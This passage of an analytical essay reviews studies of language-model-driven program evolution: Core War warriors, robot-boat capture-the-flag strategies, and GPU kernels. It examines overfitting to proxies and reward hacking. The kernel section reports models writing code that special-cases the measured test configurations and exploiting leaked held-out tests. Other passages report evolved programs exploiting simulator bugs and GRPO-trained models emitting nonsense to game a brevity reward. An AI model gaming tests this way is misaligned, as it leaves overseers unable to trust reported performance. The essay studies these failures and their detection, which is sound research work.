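The capture-the-flag testers spent six hours finding weaknesses in two trained players. Core War, a programming game from 1984, allows much wider tests without human testers, because hobbyists have published hundreds of programs for a new player to fight. Kumar and colleagues used these programs to measure how well evolved players do against opponents they never trained on.

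In Core War, two or more programs, called warriors, share one block of memory and try to crash each other. The memory is a ring of 8,000 cells, each holding one instruction, and the programs take turns executing one instruction. Nothing separates code from data, so a program can overwrite its opponent or itself. Warriors usually attack with an instruction called DAT, which ends any process that tries to execute it.

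Corewar Docs' *Warriors* describes Dwarf, a simple four-line program. The first line adds 4 to a pointer, the second copies a DAT into the cell at that pointer, the third jumps back to the first, and the fourth stores the DAT and the pointer. Dwarf therefore puts a DAT into every fourth cell and relies on the opponent executing one. Other programs copy themselves around memory or search for the opponent before they attack. A program can also start extra threads, and it is eliminated only when all its threads have ended.

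### Points for staying alive

Kumar and colleagues score a battle between N programs over T time steps by handing out N/T points at every step and dividing them equally among the programs still alive:

$$\text{fitness}_i=\sum_{\tau=1}^{T}\frac{N}{T}\cdot\frac{A_i(\tau)}{\sum_{j}A_j(\tau)}$$

Here A is 1 while a program is alive and 0 after it dies. Suppose two programs fight and one dies halfway. They split the 1 point available in the first half, so each gets 0.5. The survivor then gets the full point for the second half, so the final scores are 1.5 and 0.5. If both survive to the end, they get 1 each.

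This is a mild form of shaping, since a loser that lasts longer outscores one that dies at once. Fitness is averaged over 20 battles from random starting positions, and the program with the higher average counts as the winner, even if it won fewer battles. For example, a program might win 12 battles with the opponent dying 90% of the way through, and lose the other 8 by dying 10% of the way through. Its average fitness would be 0.7 and its opponent's 1.3, so it would lose the comparison.

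In larger battles, a program can also score well without attacking. If three programs fight and two destroy each other halfway through, the third scores 2 points out of 3 even if it never attacked. Evolution in these battles can therefore favour programs that hide, which may be of little use in one-on-one battles.

### Mutation by language model, and an archive of styles

GPT-4.1 mini, the language model that writes and rewrites the programs, receives no battle results, so it has no direct information about which opponents a program lost to. That information reaches it through selection, which determines which programs remain available for rewriting.

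Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced the MAP-Elites archive in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015). The user chooses the features that separate one style from another. Kumar and colleagues chose the number of threads a program starts and the number of memory cells it touches. A program with thousands of threads therefore never competes for a place with a program that has three. At the end of a round, the fittest program in the whole archive becomes the champion.

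To test whether this variety helps, Kumar and colleagues put all programs in a single cell, where only the fittest survives. Fitness then rose less in every round, especially the later ones. Because fitness was measured against the training opponents, this result shows that the archive helps raise the proxy, but not how much it helps against other programs.

### One opponent per run

In the first experiment, evolution had a fixed target. Kumar and colleagues took 294 human-written programs and ran a separate search of 1,000 iterations against each one. They then tested the evolved programs against the whole set:

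| Programs tested | Human programs beaten | Beaten or tied |
|---|---|---|
| One program written by the model in a single attempt (average) | 1.7% | – |
| Eight such attempts, counted together | 22.1% | – |
| All evolved programs, counted together | 89.1% | 96.3% |
| One evolved program (average) | – | 27.9% |

The 96.3% is a specialist score, the share of human programs that at least one of the evolved programs beats or ties. The 27.9% is a generalist score, the share that a single program beats or ties.

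The specialists' collective score can be high even when each program loses to most opponents. If each evolved program beat only the opponent it trained on, the collective score would be 100% and the average individual score 0.3%. Scattered wins and ties also add up across a group. If each program beat or tied a random 27.9% of opponents, the probability that ten programs would all lose to a given opponent would be 0.721¹⁰, or 3.8%, so their collective score would be about 96.2%. Real results are less random because some opponents are hard for every program.

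The collective score would matter to a player who could see the opponent before choosing a program, but a player who has to enter one program in a tournament needs the generalist score.

Kumar and colleagues conclude that the programs are brittle and likely overfitted to their training opponents. The wide gap between the two scores makes that plausible, but the scores do not measure overfitting directly. The collective score counts a win by any of the evolved programs, so it does not show how often a program beats its own training opponent, which is the figure to compare with 27.9%. It is also unclear whether this is a case of divergence. The proxy rose much further than the true objective, but these results do not show the objective falling. The evolved programs did much better against the whole set than the model's first attempts, so some of what they learned carried over.

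### A new opponent every round

In the second experiment, the opponents changed from round to round instead of staying fixed. Each run started with one human-written program, and the first round evolved a program to beat it. Every later round evolved a new program to beat the champions of the last K rounds, all in the same battle. Kumar and colleagues ran this from 96 starting programs, with K set to 1, 3 or 10.

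Because fitness here is only relative, Kumar and colleagues had each champion fight 317 human-written programs one at a time. They defined a champion's generality as the share of these programs it beat or tied, and never used the results for selection. Average generality rose over the rounds for all three values of K, so even a single opponent was enough to raise it, provided that opponent kept changing.

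A longer history mainly reduced cycling. With a history of ten past champions, there were 77% fewer rock-paper-scissors triplets among the champions than with a history of one. A group of weak programs could also be free of cycles, so the results against human-written programs are better evidence of strength.

Champions from different runs also became more alike in their results against the 317 programs, although their source code stayed just as varied. Kumar and colleagues compare this to how eyes evolved separately in insects and mammals. The convergence was weak and visible only across many runs. Champions that behave alike may share weaknesses, which makes them less useful for testing one another.

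The rise in generality is good evidence that the later champions of a run are more robust than the earlier ones. Comparing them with the specialists is harder, because the two experiments differ in more than the choice of opponents. The multi-round runs continued the search for longer, and each round's archive began with all earlier champions, including the human program that started the run. An evolved champion could therefore descend from human code, whereas the specialists' archives contained no human programs at the start.

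Kumar and colleagues say on their project page that the method produces robust programs without training on a large set of human-written ones, but they do not compare it with such training. One could train on 200 human-written programs, test on the other 117, and see whether their method does better.

### How far to trust the 317 programs

Kumar and colleagues describe the 317 programs as unseen, but do not say whether they include the 96 starting programs or the 294 from the first experiment. Even complete overlap would have little direct effect, because each run starts with one human program. That program would be only 0.3% of the 317, which is too little to explain a steady rise.

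Similarity between related programs could matter more. Core War programmers publish several versions of a program and borrow from one another, and *What is Core War?*, a news page for the game, describes a past leader of one ranking as built partly in the style of an earlier program. A run that starts from one version might later face several close relatives in the gauge. Removing each starting program and its relatives from the results would show whether this matters. If all 96 starting programs are in the gauge, dropping them would still leave 221 opponents.

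The language model's training data may also have included some of these programs, since they were on public websites. Its 1.7% success rate in single attempts suggests that it had not memorised many winners.

The gauge and the proxy use the same simulator, so a flaw in it can affect both. Kumar and colleagues report that programs written by the language model exploited edge cases in the simulator, such as exponential growth that produced extremely large integers. They changed the code to handle these cases, and the published results come from the corrected version. If another such flaw remained, a program exploiting it might beat the human-written programs as easily as its training opponents, which would also raise its measured generality.

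### The program that beat 80%

The paper prints the code of two evolved programs. One of them, Spiral Bomber Optimized v22, beat 254 of the 317 human programs (80.13%) and beat or tied 268 (84.54%). Kumar and colleagues chose it as an example of strong general performance, so they selected it partly on the same measure, and its score may overstate its general performance because of the winner's curse.

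The runs with the longest history covered 20 rounds for each of the 96 starting programs, which gives 1,920 archives and 1,920 champions. If every champion could beat 72% of human programs in general, a result measured against 317 randomly drawn opponents would typically be off by about 2.5 points, and the best of 1,920 independent results would be about 80%. Luck in the choice of opponents could therefore explain at most about 8 points. The program's true win rate is probably closer to 80%, because champions differ in real strength and relatives share their luck. The program is still exceptional, and its result does not indicate what a typical run produces.

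Donaghy and Rastogi (2026), in *DEI*, reran the method with four newer language models. In runs with a single model, the champions' peak generality averaged between 65% and 77.5%, depending on the model. When four different models worked in parallel and exchanged champions, the figures were 70% to 85%, with the same total number of model calls. Here too, the generality scores also determine which round is reported, because a peak is the best result of several rounds. This inflates the figures for both kinds of run, so it affects the levels more than the comparison. Noise is a larger problem, because each condition had only a few runs and the averages and spreads are consistent with a reserved set of only 20 human programs, where a single opponent changes the score by 5 percentage points.

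### Stronger opponents and other judges

The share of a collection that a program beats is hard to interpret without knowing how strong the collection is, even when that share is 80%. The 317 programs came from two public code repositories. Core War players usually test on a benchmark instead. Corewar Docs' *Benchmarks* describes a benchmark as a set of programs selected for consistent difficulty across a representative range of strategies.

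In an online discussion that frontpage reproduces, an anonymous reader reported a "quick and dirty check" of both printed programs on the Wilkies benchmark, using a different simulator. Spiral Bomber scored 85 and the other program scored 34. The reader added that an older evolution program, which does not use a language model, had produced a warrior that scored 93.

These scores are points, not percentages, and the scale seems to be three points for a win and one for a draw, with a maximum of 300. This fits Redcoder's *Warriors in group #143*, which lists a human-written program that won 17% of its rounds, drew 38% and scored 88.5 on what seems to be the same benchmark. On that scale, Spiral Bomber's 85 points mean it won at most about 28% of its rounds.

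The two results do not strictly contradict each other, because one counts opponents and the other counts rounds, and a program that usually draws but sometimes wins can beat an opponent overall. But the simplest explanation is that the benchmark's programs are much stronger than the average program among the 317. The benchmark has only twelve programs, and corewar.info's *The Corewar Benchmarks* calls the set a bit out of date and lists a much tougher successor. The check needs to be repeated with documented settings, but it suggests that 80% on the original gauge is far from expert level.

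Koenigstuhl, an archive that has run since 1997, takes the strength of opponents into account in its main ranking. Every program fights every other, and the ranking then adds the results against the top half of the list with a weight of one half, the results against the top third with a weight of one third, and so on. Victories over strong programs therefore count more than victories over weak ones, which lowers the rank of a program that mostly beats beginners' work.

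In November 2026, Arvon, by Stefan Kammann and "Forge-AI", ranked first among 1,115 programs in one of the archive's main categories. *What is Core War?* describes Kammann's project as assisted by a language model. Neither page describes Arvon as a product of evolution, so it serves only as a comparison. It does show that work with language models can reach the top of a demanding ranking, so Spiral Bomber's modest benchmark score does not mark the limit of what such models can contribute.

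### Predicting generality without a battle

Measuring generality is slow because each program has to fight 317 opponents for up to 80,000 time steps per battle, so Kumar and colleagues tried to predict it from the source code alone. They converted each program's code into a list of numbers using a text-embedding model, which gives similar texts similar numbers, and fitted a linear formula to the measured generality. On test programs, the formula explained 46% of the variation in generality (R² = 0.461). They suggest that better predictors might filter out weak programs before they fight, or replace the battles during the search.

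An R² of 0.461 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.68 between predicted and measured generality. By the breeders' formula, choosing the top 10% of programs by predicted generality would yield about 68% of the improvement in one generation that choosing by measured generality would, with a tiny fraction of the computation.

The formula's predictions would probably become less accurate as evolution continued. The formula was fitted to programs that had evolved to win battles, in which certain code features correlate with winning. Once predictions replace battles, a rewrite that adds those features scores well whether or not the program still works. Changing a single number can break a program but barely alter its text, and so probably its predicted score.

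The raw source code also contains names and comments. Kumar and colleagues warn that the comments, which the language model wrote, may be false. If later, stronger champions tend to have names like "Optimized v22", the formula may predict higher scores for programs with such names. Evolution could then raise a program's predicted score just by changing its name, which would be a simple form of reward hacking.

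The test result may also be too optimistic. Kumar and colleagues do not say how they separated the test programs from those used for fitting. If they split them at random, near-copies from the same run could be in both sets, and the formula could score well only because it was fitted to close relatives of the test programs. Holding out entire runs would better test whether the formula works on a new line of programs.

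If the designer selected programs by the prediction, the 317 human programs would also no longer be an independent test. The formula was trained on battles against them, so selecting by it would indirectly select for results against them. The designer would then need new opponents to test the selected programs.

Using the formula only as a filter is much safer. A program with a name that made it look stronger than it was would get an undeserved battle, but it would still have to win to enter the archive. The filter would also reject some good programs, most likely those written in styles the formula was not based on, which are the programs the archive is meant to preserve.

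## Maritime capture-the-flag: quick scores, unseen opponents and an outside competition

Core War researchers can test an evolved program on hundreds of opponents that hobbyists have published, but most games offer far fewer. In maritime capture-the-flag, a game for small robot boats, Li and colleagues had ten ready-made opponents and used only five of them for selection. They also entered an evolved player in an international competition, where other teams supplied the opponents and the organisers set the scoring rule.

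Two teams of three boats play for ten minutes on a field 160 metres long and 80 metres wide. A boat earns 0.1 points for grabbing the enemy flag, which it does by coming within 10 metres of it. It earns 1 more point for capturing the flag by carrying it to a corner of its own half. Defenders can tag any intruder within 10 metres, which puts it out of play temporarily. The points are the same as in the invented flag game described earlier, but the competition ranks teams by total captures, so a grab without a capture doesn't improve a team's rank.

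Li and colleagues first tried reinforcement learning, but the players it produced did not beat handwritten strategies. They then evolved the handwritten code itself with a system called FAMOU, in which a language model rewrites whole strategy files. Some of the new files contained tactics that the originals lacked. One file simulates the next 1.5 seconds for each of 23 possible headings before choosing one.

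### From mutation to the opponent pool

A FAMOU run starts from four handwritten strategies. To choose a parent, the system picks the program with the highest value of

$$\bar{s}_i + c\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{n_i}}$$

Here s̄ᵢ is the program's average fitness, nᵢ is how often it has been a parent, N is the number of parent choices so far and c is a constant. The second term favours programs that have had few chances. After 100 choices, the square root is 3.0 for a program that has been a parent once and 0.96 for one that has been a parent ten times. A new candidate then goes through these steps:

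1. The language model rewrites the parent's file, guided by one of five instructions, which range from tuning constants to designing a completely different algorithm.
2. If the file is valid, the candidate plays three games against each opponent. Its fitness is the weighted average F = Σ wᵢmᵢ, where mᵢ measures how well it did against opponent i and the weights add up to 1. The measure is either the win rate or the average score divided by 5, with a maximum of 1.
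3. A candidate that looks like a new best plays 20 games against each opponent.
4. If those games confirm its strength, it becomes the champion and joins the opponent pool with a high weight, so later candidates have to beat it too.
5. The system finds the opponent against which the champion has its lowest win rate and doubles that opponent's weight.

In Li and colleagues' pseudocode, the new champion joins the pool and the weights change before the 20-game check, although their description relies on the longer games for both steps. Unless the check comes first, a candidate that was merely lucky could become an opponent for the rest of the run.

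Doubling one weight means shrinking the others, so that the total stays at 1:

$$w_{\text{weak}}' = 2w_{\text{weak}}, \qquad w_j' = w_j\cdot\frac{1-2w_{\text{weak}}}{1-w_{\text{weak}}}$$

With five equally weighted opponents, the troublesome one's weight rises from 0.2 to 0.4, and each of the other weights falls from 0.2 to 0.15 (0.2 × 0.6/0.8).

This can change which candidate wins selection. Suppose the champion wins 80% of its games against four opponents and 20% against the fifth. Its fitness is 0.68 with equal weights and 0.56 after the change. A candidate that wins 70% against the four and 50% against the fifth goes from 0.66 to 0.62, so it now ranks above the champion. The champion's fitness has dropped even though its play hasn't changed, so a chart of fitness across a reweighting does not measure progress.

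The rule also needs a limit. If the same opponent stays the most troublesome, a second doubling raises its weight to 0.8 and leaves 0.05 for each of the others. A third doubling would raise it to 1.6 and make the other weights negative, so candidates would gain fitness by losing to those opponents.

### How little three games measure

Li and colleagues added the 20-game check because the quick scores proved unreliable. In preliminary experiments, scores from three games per opponent had a Spearman correlation of only 0.11 with scores from 20 to 40 games, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. The p-value was 0.69, so unrelated rankings would produce a correlation at least this far from zero about 69% of the time. By the breeders' formula, selecting on a score that has a correlation of 0.11 with true strength brings only about a ninth of the improvement that selecting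 on true strength would.

The correlation is a rough estimate. Those two numbers together imply a sample of about 15 strategies, and with so few, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.6. The correlation is weak partly because of sampling error, which is about 13 percentage points for a win rate over 15 games. Reweighting raises the quick score's typical error slightly, to about 14 points once one opponent has a weight of 0.4, because three games then make up 40% of the score.

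### Seen and unseen opponents

Li and colleagues compared FAMOU with OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, two other systems that evolve code with language models. Both of these use a fixed set of opponents. OpenEvolve keeps a single population, while ShinkaEvolve keeps several and rejects candidates too similar to existing ones. Each of the three systems ran three times with each of two language models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini-2.5-Flash. After 400 iterations, the final players faced ten opponents for 20 games each. Only five of these opponents had been used in selection.

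| System | Language model | Win rate, seen opponents | Win rate, unseen opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAMOU | DeepSeek | 0.743 | 0.617 |
| ShinkaEvolve | DeepSeek | 0.780 | 0.342 |
| OpenEvolve | DeepSeek | 0.688 | 0.312 |
| FAMOU | Gemini | 0.776 | 0.530 |
| ShinkaEvolve | Gemini | 0.523 | 0.335 |
| OpenEvolve | Gemini | 0.452 | 0.262 |

(Three of the seen win rates follow from the published averages.)

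ShinkaEvolve with DeepSeek has the highest win rate against seen opponents, so a designer who looked only at those results would choose it. It won barely a third of its games against unseen opponents. FAMOU's win rate with the same model fell much less, from 0.743 to 0.617.

Overfitting to the training opponents is the more likely explanation for why ShinkaEvolve's gap is 31 points wider than FAMOU's. The unseen opponents may also be harder, but both systems faced the same opponents, so that cannot explain the difference. These results are from the end of each run, so they don't show whether ShinkaEvolve's win rate against unseen opponents ever fell during training, as it would in a case of divergence.

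The size of the gap can mislead, though. With Gemini, FAMOU's gap was 25 points, compared with 19 for each rival, but the rivals' win rates had less room to drop because neither won much more than half its games even against the opponents it trained on. The win rate against unseen opponents is a better guide, and FAMOU's was the highest with both models. With DeepSeek, it led ShinkaEvolve by 27.5 points, and the standard deviation across runs was 7 points for FAMOU and 5 for ShinkaEvolve. With Gemini, the lead was 19.5 points and the standard deviations were 14 and 11, so with three runs each, that result is much less certain.

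Li and colleagues credit the growing opponent pool for FAMOU's lead. With DeepSeek, FAMOU found ten different champions, and each became a new opponent for later candidates to beat. But the comparison gave every system the same number of iterations, not the same computing time. FAMOU played many extra games in its 20-game checks, which may account for some of its lead.

Li and colleagues report the held-out result at iteration 400 for every run instead of at the best checkpoint, so they did not use the held-out gauge to pick a winner. The peak figures in the Core War rerun lacked this safeguard. It is less certain that the unseen opponents differ enough from the seen ones. One unseen strategy assigns roles by auction and another steers around enemies in a vortex pattern, but one of the four original strategies already does both. Strategies written by people outside the team would probably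 be a harder test.

The final players also played each other in a round-robin of 1,800 games. FAMOU with DeepSeek had the highest average win rate, 0.698. OpenEvolve with DeepSeek did better than ShinkaEvolve with DeepSeek in their games against each other, although ShinkaEvolve had the higher win rate against both the seen and the unseen opponents. How two players rank can therefore depend on which opponents they are tested against.

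### Removing one mechanism at a time

To see which parts of FAMOU mattered, Li and colleagues removed them one at a time, using Gemini. They report the results as a Combined Score, which adds together the win rate and the average margin (the player's points minus its opponent's):

$$\text{CS} = 0.7\times\text{win rate} + 0.3\times\min\left(1,\ \frac{\max(0,\ \text{margin})}{5}\right)$$

| Version | Combined Score | Change | p-value |
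|---|---|---|---|
| Full FAMOU | 0.521 | – | – |
| Champions do not join the pool | 0.450 | −0.071 | 0.084 |
| No 20-game evaluation | 0.385 | −0.136 | 0.002 |
| No reweighting | 0.424 | −0.097 | 0.160 |
| None of the three | 0.432 | −0.089 | 0.020 |

Removing only the longer evaluation gave a worse result than removing all three mechanisms. A plausible explanation is that with three games per opponent, lucky candidates become champions and fill the pool, and the system doubles the weight of whichever opponent happened to win. A system without a growing pool or reweighting avoids both errors.

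It may also be chance, because Li and colleagues ran each reduced version only once. In three runs of the full version with Gemini, the Combined Score had a standard deviation of 0.108, so single runs of two equally good versions would typically differ by about 0.15. All four drops in the table are smaller than that. The difference between the version without longer evaluation and the version without any of the mechanisms is 0.047, less than a third of that amount. Li and colleagues describe the ablations as suggestive, which seems right.

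The low p-values come from comparing two finished players, one from each version, across ten opponents. The 0.002 is the smallest value this test can give with ten opponents, and it means that the full version's player did better against every one. This is strong evidence that one player was better, but it doesn't show that the full version reliably produces better players, because a second run of either version might have produced a very different player.

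The three mechanisms seem to be only part of the reason for FAMOU's success. Without any of them (bottom row), FAMOU still scored 0.432 with Gemini, while ShinkaEvolve averaged 0.319 and OpenEvolve 0.257. FAMOU's prompts or its way of organising the population may account for much of the difference. This version selected on quick scores alone, yet it improved on the original strategies, the best of which had a Combined Score of only 0.145. So the quick scores were probably more useful than a correlation of 0.11 implies, unless the language model's rewrites improved the players with little help from selection.

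Li and colleagues give only Combined Scores for the reduced versions. Separate results for seen and unseen opponents would have shown whether the growing pool is what reduced the overfitting.

### The Combined Score is a proxy too

The competition ranks players by total captures, and a player can do well on the Combined Score without making many. Take two invented players that each play ten games. To keep the sums simple, the points for grabs are left out, which does not affect the order:

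| | Player A | Player B |
|---|---|---|
| Results | Nine 1–0 wins, one 0–0 draw | Six 5–0 wins, four 0–1 losses |
| Win rate | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Average margin | 0.9 | 2.6 |
| Combined Score | 0.63 + 0.054 = 0.684 | 0.42 + 0.156 = 0.576 |
| Total captures | 9 | 30 |

Player A has the higher Combined Score, but player B makes more than three times as many captures and would finish far ahead in the competition. This happens because the Combined Score's weights favor wins. One more win in ten games adds 0.07 to the score, while ten more captures spread over games already won add only 0.06.

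In the reported results, nearly all of the Combined Score comes from winning. The best version of FAMOU scored 0.526, of which 0.476 came from its win rate. Its win rate was 12 percentage points higher than that of ShinkaEvolve using the same model, but its average margin was only slightly larger, at 0.83 points compared with 0.73. FAMOU's margin had a standard deviation of 0.32 between runs, so this difference could easily be due to chance. Of the measures Li and colleagues report, the margin is the closest to a count of captures, although it subtracts the opponent's points, which the competition's ranking ignores. FAMOU's clear lead in win rate is therefore weak evidence that its players capture more flags.

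FAMOU has a similar mismatch. According to the instructions given to the language model, the ranking depends on captures, and a 5–0 win is worth five times as much as a 1–0 win. But selection may use win rates, in which case a rewrite that turned 1–0 wins into 5–0 wins would gain nothing. If it uses scores, 5–0 wins count for more, but so do repeated grabs, as in the invented flag game. Li and colleagues report no player that exploited this.

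### The competition as referee

The competition takes place at AAMAS, a yearly conference on autonomous agents. The conference's *Competitions* page lists the 2026 event as the third. According to Li and colleagues, the player that FAMOU evolved came first in the round-robin on real boats and third in simulation.

These placings add three things to the benchmark: teams were ranked by captures, other teams wrote the opponents, and half of the result came from games on real water. Playing on real water can expose a flaw that no simulated opponent would reveal, whether or not that opponent was used in selection. *Pyquaticus* (Crowley, Long and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from a two-a-side version of the game. A team trained to imitate recorded human play, without any evolution, won 99 of 100 simulated games against a scripted team. On the Charles River in Massachusetts, it won one game,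 drew one and lost one against the same scripted team. Three games is a very small sample, but a team with a true win rate of 99% would win at most one of three games only about 3 times in 10,000.

Crowley and colleagues attribute the difference to currents, wind and inaccuracies in the simulated boat. In the simulator that produced the training data, boats bounced off the edge of the field. On the river, the current sometimes pushed a boat over the edge, which counts as a tag under the rules. The boats also wove from side to side, partly because the team switched between extreme headings to hold a course. FAMOU's player can choose headings as little as one degree apart, so it may have avoided this weaving.

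Real boats can also collide. *The First International Maritime Capture the Flag Competition* (Dasgupta, Novitzky and colleagues, 2025) reports a trade-off between winning and safety in the 2024 competition, and a key difference between teams was how they handled collisions. Neither of FAMOU's fitness measures penalizes collisions. FAMOU still placed first on hardware, which suggests that this omission did not hurt it much, at least compared with the other entries.

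How independent a test the competition was depends on when teams could see the results. *First Call for Participation* (Dasgupta, 2025), the call for entries to the 2025 event, describes a qualifying round in which each entry played the top ten teams on a leaderboard immediately after submission. Teams could see their scores and submit again, so a team might have used the leaderboard to choose its player. After the deadline for final entries, the ten best teams played each other on real boats at West Point. If the 2026 event worked the same way, no team could have tuned its player to the results on real boats, so those results are a more independent test than the leaderboard scores.

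A ranking gives little information about how much better one player was than the next, and hardware rounds tend to have few games. FAMOU's player finished third in simulation, so two others made more captures there. Selecting on win rates may have reduced its captures, or its rivals may simply have been stronger. The competition is good evidence that FAMOU can produce a strong player under the real rules. The results do not show whether the player's strength came from the longer evaluation, the growing pool or the reweighting, because Li and colleagues do not report entering a player from a reduced version, from OpenEvolve or from ShinkaEvolve.

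### Evolved programs that recognise the test

Matches against unseen opponents showed that some players had overfitted, but win rates cannot show how their code did it. In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Gallego (2026) read the code of GPU kernels, which are small programs that run on a graphics processor. Their fitness depends on speed, and they do not play games, so they serve only as a comparison.

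Ten of the 22 tasks were in scientific computing and twelve were in cryptography. In each run, one of three language models (Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.5) repeatedly rewrote the best program so far, replacing it only when the new version scored higher. The score came from a few configurations, usually three (for example, three input sizes), and any wrong answer reduced it to zero. After the last round, Gallego measured the best program once on a configuration the search had not used.

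Of 53 programs that became at least 5% faster on the measured configurations, 16 failed to achieve a similar gain on the held-out one. Their causes were:

| Cause | Cases | Example | Speed on measured configurations | Speed on held-out configuration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The program favours the measured configurations | 9 | A fast path for degree 2, the only degree measured | 8.14 times the original | 0.90 times |
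| Code that the search never ran is wrong | 2 | A wrong constant for a second number system | 36.5 times | Wrong answers |
| The method suits only the measured data | 3 | A way of sharing work that needs evenly spread data | 6.87 times | 1.02 times |
| There is no room for improvement | 2 | The hardware has already reached its memory limit | 1.40 times | 1.01 times |

The last two cases are harmless, which leaves 14 real failures. This total is more reliable than the breakdown. Language models graded the cases under Gallego's review, and a second grader that couldn't see the first grades agreed in 15 of 21 cases. The rate is also approximate, because the experiments used one type of chip and ran each combination of task and model only once.

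In three runs, Gallego also later measured every intermediate winner on the held-out configuration. At first, speed on the measured configurations and speed on the held-out one moved together. Once a program treated the measured configurations specially, its measured speed kept rising while its held-out speed fell below that of the original program, or its answers became wrong. These runs show divergence, which the win rates against seen and unseen opponents in capture-the-flag could not.

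Nobody asked the models to cheat, and the task descriptions required code that worked for any configuration. Gallego concludes that selection pressure alone produces the gaming, but the experiment doesn't quite establish this, because the models also saw the results for each configuration after every round. Opus called degree 2 "the benchmark case" when it wrote a fast path for it, so its knowledge of the test probably contributed along with selection.

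FAMOU gives its language model similar information, since the prompt includes the results against each opponent. A strategy file could in principle contain a branch for a specific opponent. This would be harder than in a kernel, which can read the configuration, because a boat would have to infer its opponent's identity from the way the opponent moves. Li and colleagues do not report any such branch, but it would be easy to search the evolved code for one.

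### When the held-out test leaks

Three of Gallego's task descriptions accidentally revealed the held-out configuration. Some models wrote a separate code branch for it, and their programs passed the test. The figures above count these passes as successes, so models wrote code for specific configurations more often than those figures show.

Gallego then ran the three tasks again with each model, once with the leak and once without. With the leak, four of the nine winning programs had a branch for the held-out configuration. Without it, the same four pairings of model and task produced programs with no such branch. Seven of the nine programs passed with the leak and eight passed without it, but one pass seems to have depended on the leak. GPT-5.5's program for a lattice-cryptography task ran at 2.31 times the original speed on the held-out configuration when the description revealed that configuration,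 and at 0.68 times when it did not.

On another task, GPT-5.5 prepared for the held-out configuration even without the leak, because the configuration was one of a few standard sizes that anyone who knows the field could guess. Gallego therefore recommends held-out tests that a model can neither look up nor guess, such as an input size that is not a power of two. In capture-the-flag, the equivalent would be opponents whose code has never been public.

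Gallego also proves a limit on how much a search can inflate its score. Suppose the score runs from 0 to 1, the N test cases are random draws from all possible cases, and the search receives k bits of feedback in total. Then, with probability 1 − β, the measured score exceeds the true one by at most

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{(k+1)\ln 2 + \ln(1/\beta)}{2N}}$$

A search that learns only whether each candidate beat the current best receives one bit per round. For ten rounds, three test cases and 95% confidence, r is 1.33, which exceeds the whole range of the score and so guarantees nothing. Reducing r to 0.1 would take about 530 test cases. A search of 400 rounds, as long as one of FAMOU's, would need about 14,000 randomly drawn opponents to reach the same r.

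The formula covers the worst possible search, and real searches usually inflate their scores much less. FAMOU's feedback was also far richer than one bit per round, which weakens the guarantee further. Even so, the numbers are enough to see why a few opponents never used in selection can be more informative than many more games against the opponents used in it.

### Google's advice for evolving programs

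Google gives practical advice to users of AlphaEvolve, its own system for evolving programs with language models. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* lists three risks:

- If the score is a weighted sum, the search may raise one part and neglect the others. The remedy is to lower that part's weight, which may take two or three trial runs.
- If breaking a rule costs points, the search may accept the cost because the gain is larger. The remedy is a much larger penalty, or an instruction that such solutions are invalid whatever their score.
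- The search may exploit the program that calculates the score. The remedy is to fix the random seeds and to check winners on held-out data after the experiment.

The first risk applies to any search that selects on a measure like the Combined Score, which weights wins far more heavily than captures. Choosing better weights requires knowing what the designer wants, and in this case the competition's rules define that.

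Random seeds determine chance events in the games, such as when a boat is out of action, so fixing them gives all candidates the same luck and makes the comparison fairer. But if the same three games recur in every generation, evolution can adapt to them, and a perfectly repeatable score may then be a poor guide to other games. Using new seeds for each generation, and the same seeds for every candidate within it, would keep most of the fairness.

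Google Cloud also recommends simple checks, such as blocking dangerous functions, hiding the scoring code from the language model and distrusting programs that finish in microseconds. These checks would catch crude cheating, but probably not a fast path for degree 2, which is ordinary code that gives correct answers. Held-out data would catch it only if the final check measured speed. Eight of the nine kernels that favoured the measured configurations gave correct answers on the held-out configuration but were slower than the program they started from. The equivalent check for a capture-the-flag player would be to count its captures against unseen opponents.

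## Short answers from language models: does evolution hack less?

Neither evolution nor reinforcement learning is immune to reward hacking, since an agent trained with evolution exploited the Q\*bert bug and one trained with reinforcement learning drove its racing boat in circles in a lagoon. Some researchers nevertheless argue that evolution strategies are less prone to it. Their main experiment trains a language model to give short answers, so it is relevant to game-playing agents only if the mechanism behind the result also works in games.

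### Rewarding a model for brevity

In *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2026, first posted in September 2025), Qiu, Gan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with about 7 billion parameters. The reward depended on how short the model's answers were, with no direct check of whether they were right. They trained the model on only two questions, one of which was "3 + 5", and tested it on eight others.

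The study compared ES with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a reinforcement learning method that samples a group of answers to each question and makes the better ones more likely. Each method produced 30 answers per question in each of 1,000 rounds, with four runs per setting. GRPO can include a penalty, with strength β, for drifting from the original model. KL divergence measures this drift by comparing the probabilities that the two models give to the same text, and is zero if those probabilities are identical. ES had no such penalty.

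| Method | Reward | Drift (KL) | Nonsense answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, β = 0 | 0.867 | 0.861 | In some runs |
| GRPO, β = 0.01 | 0.871 | 1.354 | In some runs |
| GRPO, β = 0.0167 | 0.911 | 1.591 | None observed |
| GRPO, β = 0.0464 | 0.881 | 1.384 | None observed |
| ES, σ = 0.001 | 0.889 | 0.274 | None observed |
| ES, σ = 0.0015 | 0.919 | 0.813 | None observed |

With a weak penalty or none, GRPO sometimes produced short answers made of nonsensical symbols instead of words. Qiu and colleagues identified hacking by these answers. They left the hacked runs out of the averages, so the first two rows do not show how well those runs scored or how far they drifted.

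This way of identifying hacking would miss a wrong answer that was short and fluent. Each test question has a known answer, such as "Paris" or "84", but the comparison uses reward and drift instead of the share of correct answers. The opening post of *Replacing RL w/ Parameter-based Evolutionary Strategies*, a forum discussion of the 2025 version, says that ES also hacked in a couple of examples, though in far fewer than reinforcement learning did. A count of correct answers would be more informative than either description.

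The drift figures cannot replace such a count. Among the GRPO settings in the table, the one with the largest drift had no observed hacking. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) also shows that distance from the original model is not enough to rank optimisation methods by their vulnerability to hacking.

The experiment also had few runs. ES had twelve, counting a third noise setting, and twelve runs without hacking are compatible with a true hacking rate of up to about 26%. The task gives hacking little advantage, because the correct answer to "3 + 5" is a single character and nonsense can hardly be shorter. The experiment therefore does not show what ES does when an exploit scores far higher than intended play, as the Q\*bert bug did.

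### Why an exploit might earn less under ES

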